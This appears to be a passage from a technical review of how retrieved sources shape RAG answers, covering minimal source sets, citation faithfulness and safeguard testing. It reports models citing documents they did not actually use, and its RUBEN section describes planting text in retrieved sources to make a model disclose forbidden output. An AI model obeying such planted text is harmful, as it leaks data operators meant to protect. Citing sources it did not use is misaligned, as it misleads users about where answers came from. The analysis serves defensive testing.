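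The low figure for WebQSP supports the simple explanation that the answers came from the facts in the prompt. But it measures how often the models gave an answer from trained knowledge, and they may have learned the answer in training more often than they gave it. The remaining facts could have led a model to decline or answer wrongly, as the unhelpful documents did in Yeh and Li's tests.

Questions about invented events avoid most of this uncertainty. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of fictional events, on which four models answered only 1.7 to 4.0 percent of questions correctly without documents. Apart from a few lucky guesses, correct answers to such questions have to come from the sources. In practice, this may be nearly true of questions about a company's private files, but it isn't true of questions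 about well-known people and places.

### Sources outside the set

A source may be missing from a reported set because another source can take its place, as with S1 and S2 in the footbridge example. Reporting every minimal set solves this problem. It would still omit a source like D in the road bridge example, which affects the answer but belongs to no minimal retention rule or flipping removal.

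Often, most of the sources seem to have no effect on the output. Randl and colleagues found that attribution scores were high for relevant documents and near zero for the rest. In many cases, the document that the retriever had ranked first scored near zero.

The output condition also limits what a search can detect. A test for "names 1932" doesn't register a change in the model's confidence or in the sources it cites. Jain and Vedam found such changes when they duplicated a passage for Qwen-3 8B, even though its accuracy on HotpotQA stayed the same. Their prompt also asked the model which passages it had used and how confident it was. They combined changes in these reports and in the answer into one measure:

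change = 0.5 × (difference in the passages listed) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (change in confidence)

The average was 0.074 after duplicating a passage and 0.632 after deleting it. On a question comparing two musical acts, the model still answered correctly after duplication, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

The measure uses only the model's reports, not its internal states, although Ross and colleagues describe this result as a shift in the model's internal attribution. The measure also can't fall below zero, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. The result does show that a source can affect the output without changing whether the answer is correct, but the effect of duplication was small.

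Ross and colleagues tested whether several documents with the same answer help more than one. For each of 1,900 questions about fictional events, they had documents of five kinds: news, social media, corporate, encyclopedia and blog. GPT-4o could answer the question from each document alone. They gave four smaller models one document, five copies of it, five rewordings of it, or five documents of different kinds. The last column gives the results for an encyclopedia article alone, from a partly different sample of 551 questions.

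| Model | One document | Five copies | Five rewordings | Five kinds | Encyclopedia article alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

Giving the models five copies of a document instead of one made little difference, so copies can largely replace one another. But the models did better with five different documents that contained the same fact than with only one of them. A minimal set may therefore include a document that looks redundant to a reader because it repeats a fact found in another source.

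Ross and colleagues conclude that variety itself improves the answers. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer word for word or nearly so. Accuracy was 41.7 percent with one document, 42.9 percent with five copies and 64.7 percent with five kinds.

A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the five-kind context always included an encyclopedia article, the kind of document the models performed best with. For Gemma, one such article worked about as well as all five documents, and for two of the Llama models it came within about three points. Removing documents that contain the answer's wording doesn't rule out this explanation, because an encyclopedia article may still be clearer than a social media post.

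A search for minimal sets could help decide between these explanations for a particular question. The model didn't need the variety if the encyclopedia article is a retention rule by itself, but it needed more than one document if every rule contains several.

### Sources the model cites

A citation and a minimal set can name different sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

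- The cited document is one of those retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Checking a citation against the document's text covers only the first two conditions. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. The reader would see the same answer and citation if the model had used the document.

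"Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions" tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, for post-rationalization. The researchers copied a few words from one of the model's statements into a document that the model hadn't cited for it, then ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document, the citation had apparently followed the matching words. The paper reports that up to 57 percent of the model's citations were unfaithful.

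In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary for a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

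They also measured, as a control, how often the model cites the same document without the added words. When they altered a document that the model hadn't cited, the control rate was zero, so every new citation of it was due to the added words. The citation moved in 14.0 percent of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth.

When they altered a document that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited it in 79 to 90 percent of cases. But it had cited all of these documents before the change, so the high rate isn't evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues reported rates without this control, so the 57 percent figure may be too high, depending on which documents received the added words.

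Khan and Bhuyan's test shows that a few matching words can move a citation. That doesn't establish their conclusion, drawn from the corrected rates, that about one in seven citations is unfaithful on the datasets based on Wikipedia. The model may have used the article about Heath Ledger both times, in which case its original citation was faithful. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, because the model could have answered from what it learned in training.

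Training models to find correct answers didn't fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents developed from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The study was only large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

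van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with one that didn't. They then used *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into the other, and measured how far this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop.

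Many parts of the model affected whether it cited the document. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", an early layer seemed to detect that "Uganda" also appeared in the document. Copying the resulting values into the other run was enough to restore or break the tendency to cite. Van Dort and Heuss found that the values at the answer itself had less influence than they expected. The two researchers suggest that citation may depend on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

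The experiment used one fairly small model, with short prompts and a single document. In that setting, strengthening the identified parts of the model restored over 90 percent of missing citations. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the same kind of change raised the share with exactly the right citations only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. How models cite sources in longer prompts with several documents remains mostly unexplained.

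Minimal sets can help to check citations. If the model answers "1932 [S3]" to the footbridge question, the citation is misleading, because S3 has no effect on the answer. The answer "1932 [S1]" is harder to judge, because deleting S1 doesn't change the answer while S2 is still there. By a simple deletion test, the citation would be unfaithful, and so would a citation of S2. The two minimal rules, {S1} and {S2}, show that either source alone could have produced the answer, but not which one the model used when it had both.

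### How the model computed the answer

Different computations can give the same results for every combination of sources. One model might copy "1932" from source A, while in another the bridge's name in A might trigger the year learned in training. Tests that only vary which sources are present don't examine the model's internals, so they can't distinguish these cases. Yeh and Li likewise argue that outputs alone don't show whether an answer changed because the model used new evidence, suppressed its trained knowledge or decided not to answer.

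Yeh and Li compared the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, with and without a document. Random documents changed the hidden states a great deal, and large changes tended to accompany refusals. Relevant documents changed them much less, which they take as a sign that these documents mainly confirm what the model learned in training.

The results for hard questions, which a model got wrong without documents, make this reading doubtful. With a relevant document, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma answered 65.2 percent of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly, though its hidden states again changed only a little. A document can evidently determine the answer without changing the hidden states much, so the size of the change is a poor substitute for rerunning the model without the document.

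Yu and colleagues had more success predicting behaviour from hidden states. They subtracted the hidden states for a passage that agreed with the model's trained knowledge from those for a passage that contradicted it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the size of the difference scored 0.960 at predicting whether the model would follow the contradicting passage. ContextCite, which relies on removing sources, scored 0.868.

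A good predictor of the model's choice isn't necessarily part of how the model makes it. Yu and colleagues also found the direction in which the differences varied most. It scored only 0.593 as a predictor, but adding it to the hidden states was the most selective method they tested for changing which source the model followed. In OLMo 2 7B, this reversed 215 of the 500 choices that had followed trained knowledge, and accuracy stayed at 97.4 percent when the passage agreed with trained knowledge.

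Hidden states didn't show what a model had seen in training, either. Yu and colleagues used them to try to distinguish texts that five Pythia models, whose training texts are known, had seen before a certain point in training from texts that came later. The scores were between 0.505 and 0.510, about the same as guessing. A different measure might do better, but for now, looking inside a model can't reliably show whether it could have learned an answer in training.

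Randl and colleagues generally prefer explanations drawn from a model's internals because these are tied directly to how the model works. They consider methods based on inputs and outputs only statistically correct. This objection is fair when scores are estimated from a sample of prompts. It is weaker when there are ten or fewer sources, because an investigator can then test every combination and need only estimate the variation between runs. But even a complete table of outputs doesn't show the steps between prompt and answer.

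Investigators could use each approach to inform the other. Activation patching needs pairs of similar prompts that give different outputs, and a search for minimal sets produces many. For example, the road bridge model doesn't name 1932 when given A and D, but does when given A, B and D. Copying internal values between these prompts might show where B cancels the effect of D. The first prompt would need filler of the same length in B's place so that the texts line up. An internal study may also suggest that a model is only matching names, which investigators could test with a source that names the bridge but gives no date.

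### Whether the answer is supported or true

A retention rule shows that the sources bring the output about. Whether they support the output, and whether it is true, are separate matters. In all four of these invented cases, a single source makes the model name 1932, and the rule contains just that source:

| Source | Supports 1932 | 1932 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A council history that gives the right year | yes | yes |
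| A blog that gives 1932 for a bridge opened in 1934 | yes | no |
| A repair report with no opening date, which leads the model to recall the right year | no | yes |
| A planted instruction to answer 1932 for a bridge opened in 1934 | no | no |

A document can support an answer without leading the model to give it. GPT-4o had been able to answer from every document Ross and colleagues used, but Llama-3.1-8B got the answer from a single document only 72.6 percent of the time.

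Jwa and colleagues test directly whether an answer follows from a set of facts. Their program uses explicit rules, such as "the father of one's sibling is one's own father", or patterns learned from earlier questions. A set of facts passes if the program can derive an answer from it. On held-out test questions, the derived answers were correct 81.5 percent of the time for WebQSP and 62.1 percent for the harder ComplexWebQuestions. Many errors occurred because the program misinterpreted the question and derived a correct answer to a different one.

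Accepting only cases with exactly one derived answer raised accuracy to 89.8 and 95.9 percent, but just 17.6 and 4.9 percent of the questions, respectively, met that condition. So a wrong answer can pass even a strict check that it follows from the facts, and a retention rule doesn't include such a check.

False facts are even harder to detect. Jwa and colleagues put a false fact into the knowledge graph before their program selected the facts for a question. Depending on the dataset, 41 to 98 percent of the affected questions then got a wrong answer that went undetected because the false fact supported it.

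They also tried to find false facts by looking for contradictions. If two people appear in the context as parent and child in one fact and as sisters in another, one of the facts must be false. A fact can be checked this way only if another fact, or a chain of facts, connects the same two people. Only 2.6 percent of their small WebQSP contexts contained such a fact, compared with 92.7 percent of the 100-fact contexts from another retrieval method.

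Selecting only the facts needed for an answer also removed most of those that could expose an error. A minimal set of sources has the same disadvantage. In the road bridge example, D is in no minimal retention rule, but its announcement of a 1931 opening would lead a reader to check the year. An investigator can concentrate on the minimal sets to find out what produced an answer, but should also read the other sources to judge whether the answer is true, and may need evidence from outside the collection.

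### Documents that the retriever didn't fetch

A rule covers only combinations of the sources that were retrieved. Suppose the retriever later adds a fifth source, E, a council correction that dates the opening to 1933, and the model answers 1933 whenever E is present. Then {A, B} is no longer a retention rule for "names 1932".

The effect of a new source depends on the kind of set:

- A set that is sufficient alone stays so, because its prompt contains no other source.
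- A retention or omission rule may stop being one, because it now has to hold for more combinations. A set of the original sources that wasn't a rule can't become one, because the combinations that disproved it still count.
- A flipping removal may appear or disappear, because the full context has changed.

If E were instead a second history that gave 1932, {A, B} would probably still be a retention rule. But {A} would no longer be an omission rule for "does not name 1932", because the model could take the year from E. Removing A from the full context might not change the answer.

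An investigator can check some of this by testing the rule with each of the next few documents in the retriever's ranking added. This extends the claim to those documents, but a collection may contain millions. If the correct year is in a document that the retriever missed, no test on the four sources it returned will reveal it.

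## Using minimal sets to correct wrong answers and test safeguards

Rorseth and colleagues propose two practical uses for minimal retention rules. An operator can use the rules to find and correct the documents behind a wrong answer, and a security tester can use them to check whether text planted in the sources gets past a model's safeguards. In both cases, their conclusions go beyond what the search shows.

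### From a complaint to two documents

The first use appears in a medical scenario from the 2025 paper. It is an illustration, with an unnamed commercial model and no quoted documents. Several doctors notice that a research chatbot often plays down pulmonary rehabilitation (supervised exercise and breathing training) as a treatment for Long COVID, although clinicians agree that it helps. In the account by Rorseth and colleagues, a technical user then takes these steps:

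1. Pick one question to study: whether pulmonary rehabilitation is effective for treating Long COVID symptoms.
2. Collect the documents that the system uses to answer it. The model writes search queries, the retriever finds ten documents for each, and the system keeps the five with the highest relevance scores, D1 to D5.
3. Read the five documents to confirm that they are relevant. They are, so the retriever seems to be working.
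4. Give a model judge the clinical evidence and set the output condition "contradicts the clinical evidence".
5. Run the Mono Rule Miner, which finds one minimal retention rule, {D2, D4}.
6. Flag D2 and D4 for a medical expert, and remove one or both from the database in the meantime.
7. Run the search again after the expert has corrected them. It should now find no rules.

The first five steps are a sensible way to decide which documents the expert should read first. The last two steps need more tests than the scenario includes.

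### Removing one document or both

Because {D2, D4} is the only minimal rule, removing either document does stop the wrong answer in the prompt that the user studied.

The search makes ten calls in this case, eight for the combinations that contain both D2 and D4 and two for those that lack only D2 or only D4. One of the 22 combinations it never runs is {D1, D3, D5}, which remains if the operator removes both documents. The search has therefore tested removing either document alone but not both, although removing both looks more cautious.

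The untested combinations also matter because the retriever may return only some of these documents next time. In each of the following invented patterns, {D2, D4} is the only minimal retention rule:

| The model contradicts the evidence | Remove D2 | Remove D4 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when D2 and D4 are both present | Always works | Always works | Always works |
| When D2 is present, unless D5 is there without D4 | Always works | Fails if D2 appears without D5 | Always works |
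| When D2 and D4 are both present, or D1 is absent | Fails if D1 is absent | Fails if D1 is absent | Fails if D1 is absent |

In the second row, D2 might be a flawed trial, D5 a review that exposes the flaw and D4 an editorial that dismisses the review. Removing D4 leaves the flawed trial in the database, and the wrong answer returns when the retriever finds the trial without the review. The road bridge example has the same structure, since the model gives 1932 when B and D are both absent.

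In the third row, D1 is the only document with good evidence for rehabilitation. Without it, the model downplays the treatment based on what it learned in training. In that case, the database needs more good documents, and removing bad ones won't be enough.

An operator can't distinguish these patterns with a retention rule, because the rule covers only combinations in which the wrong answer is certain to appear. To stop the wrong answer reliably, the operator needs an omission rule for "the answer is acceptable". In the first row, {D2} and {D4} are both such rules. In the second, {D2} is the only minimal one. The third row has none, and the operator would learn this after one call, because the search for omission rules starts with the empty context.

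The operator also has to decide whether a refusal is acceptable. A refusal may be good enough while the expert reviews the documents, but it leaves the doctors without an answer. With only five documents, it is simplest to run the remaining 22 combinations and read the omission rules from the complete table.

### Testing the repair after retrieval changes

Removing D2 from the database also brings D6 into the context, because the system always keeps the five highest-scoring documents and D6 ranked sixth. The search never tested this new context, {D1, D3, D4, D5, D6}. If D6 repeats the error in D2, the wrong answer may return, even if {D2} was an omission rule for the original five.

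Jain and Vedam found that replacing a passage did about as much harm as deleting it, but they deliberately chose replacements that didn't support the answer. A retriever chooses documents by relevance to the question, so it may well supply another one that makes the same false claim.

Correcting the documents avoids this problem, but the check that Rorseth and colleagues suggest running afterwards is weak. The Mono Rule Miner stops after one call if the full context gives an acceptable answer, so the check is no stronger than asking the question once more. The chatbot in the scenario often gives the wrong answer, but not necessarily always. If it were wrong in 60 percent of runs, the check would pass 40 percent of the time even if no document had been corrected.

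A stronger check would have four steps:

1. Make the change in the database, then retrieve again for the original question and for the other questions that the doctors complained about, since different wordings may bring in different documents.
2. Run each new full context 59 times, as in the validation protocol for a retention rule, and check that every answer is acceptable.
3. Search each new list for omission rules for "the answer is acceptable". If every combination passes, the minimal rule is the empty set, because no document has to be absent.
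4. Rerun questions that the system answered correctly with D2 or D4 in the prompt, in case the change has made those answers worse.

The last step matters most when deleting a document, because this also removes any useful material in it. People who debug these systems disagree about how freely to delete. *RAGTrace* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 people to find and fix faults with a visual tool. One reported that, in several cases, removing noisy documents had improved retrieval more than adding context. Another thought that broad coverage was often more important and that the ranking should deal with irrelevant documents.

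### RUBEN's tests of safeguards

RUBEN applies the same search to security. The user chooses one of three ready-made systems, each with instructions that forbid a certain kind of output, and asks a question that invites it. The user can then edit the retrieved sources, planting text that urges the model to break its instructions. A rule identifies sources that reliably defeat the safeguard. Rorseth and colleagues describe these results:

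| System | Forbidden output | Original sources | With planted text, weaker model | With planted text, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Contact details for banks | Not reported | One minimal rule with two sources | No rules |
| Software | Web addresses | No rules | One minimal rule with one source | No rules |
| Employees | Personal data | No rules | No rules | No rules |

The rules found for the weaker model are useful evidence because each is based on prompts that produced the forbidden output. They also show the defender which planted texts to study. In the software system, one edited source was enough to defeat the safeguard, regardless of which other sources were present. However, these are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't name the models or give the number of runs.

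### What an empty result means

Rorseth and colleagues take the absence of rules as a sign that the safeguard works. But as with the medical check, the result means only that the model gave one safe output to one prompt. One safe run is very little evidence about how often that prompt fails, since we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 95 percent.

A smaller combination of sources might still produce the forbidden output. In a hypothetical version of the finance case, S1 and S3 contain planted text, and S2 is a page warning about fraud. The model gives the bank's number when S1 and S3 are its only sources, but refuses with every other combination. The search would run the model on the full context, get a refusal and report no rules. The safeguard would then fail the first time the retriever returned S1 and S3 without S2.

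Planted texts can also interfere with each other. A model might follow one but refuse when it receives several. The search through 50 adversarial sources is vulnerable to this, because it would have ended immediately if all 50 together had failed to produce the exploit hash.

To show that no combination of the sources defeats the safeguard, the tester should search for omission rules for "the output is safe". In the invented case, this search goes as follows:

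| Sources in the prompt | Output | What the search learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | The output is safe without any sources |
| S1, S2 or S3 alone | Safe | No single source defeats the safeguard |
| S1 and S2 | Safe | {S3} is an omission rule |
| S2 and S3 | Safe | {S1} is an omission rule |
| S1 and S3 | Gives the number | {S2} isn't an omission rule |
| All three | Not run | The empty set can't be a rule, because S1 and S3 already failed |

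The search finds the dangerous pair in seven calls. It also shows that, with these sources, omitting either S1 or S3 from the prompt is enough to prevent disclosure. If every combination had been safe, the search would have tested all eight and returned the empty set as the only minimal omission rule, which would support the stronger claim. A tester who only wants to know whether any combination defeats the safeguard can use RAGE's bottom-up search, which stops at the first one that does.

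With ten sources, this search takes up to 1,024 calls, and running each combination 59 times would take 60,416. It is more practical to run every combination once and then repeat those that seem most likely in an attack, such as the full context and each planted source alone.

The tester also needs to show that the safeguard caused the safe output. If the bank's number isn't in the sources and the model hasn't memorized it, the model can't disclose it, with or without safety instructions. In the employee case, the user first confirms that the sources contain the chief executive's home address, which is a good precaution. RUBEN also lets the user turn the safety instructions off. The same prompts should then produce the forbidden output. If they don't, the safe results are weak evidence that the instructions work. Rorseth and colleagues don't report this comparison.

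Even a complete search covers only one question and one set of planted texts. An attacker can reword the texts until one works, so a proper test of a safeguard should include many questions and many versions of the texts.

### Whether the rules help people

Rorseth and colleagues claim that rules overwhelm users less than long lists of counterfactuals do. Neither the 2025 paper nor the RUBEN paper includes a user study, and no study found for this topic gives people minimal sets of retrieved sources, so the claim is untested. Studies of related explanations give mixed results.

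Other explanations of retrieval-augmented answers do seem to help. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 after seeing explanations. However, the explanations stated the weaker answer's faults, such as having no traceable origin, and six workers made 60 percent of the judgments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people tended to rely less on wrong answers when shown sources.

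Summarizing counterfactuals as ranges may help a little. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model's prediction. Each group received either no explanation, scores for each feature, a single counterfactual or a range of counterfactual values. Only the group given ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group given no explanation.

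Röber and colleagues call ranges superior to the other explanations, but they found no significant difference between the types. None of the explanations made people better at predicting what the model would do, a skill an operator needs before removing a document. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier study in which people who saw rules said they understood the system better but were no better at predicting it. They also tended to follow its advice when it was wrong.

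Two studies tested if-then rules on decisions about loans. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), 438 people each used one of six kinds of explanation. The if-then rules, called anchors, had the lowest comprehension score, 23.0, and LIME, which draws each feature's contribution as a bar, had the highest, 41.2. But the questions favoured LIME, because about two thirds of its score came from questions about whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, which LIME shows directly and anchors don't.

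*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared rules with counterfactuals more directly in a study with 288 participants. The main analysis found no significant differences in accuracy between the types of assistance. Some evidence suggested that counterfactuals improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand than feature scores. Twelve comments described the rules as useful and easy to understand, and 12 described them as hard to understand or lacking reasoning.

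Older results conflict too. According to *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2018 that anchors helped people more than LIME, while Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped more for data in tables.

Unlike the people in most of these studies, those in Cheng and colleagues' study were repairing a system. They rated their own success at 16.7 out of 20 on average, but nobody independently checked their repairs, and the tool they used didn't show minimal sets.

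Researchers could test this directly by giving operators wrong answers with known causes. One group would see the minimal retention rules, another the minimal flipping removals and a third only the documents. The researchers would then apply each proposed repair, run the retriever again and count how often the wrong answer returned. Some questions should have a single long rule and others many short ones. The researchers should also ask operators whether removing one named document would stop the answer in a different context, to see how many mistake a retention rule for a guarantee that the repair will last.
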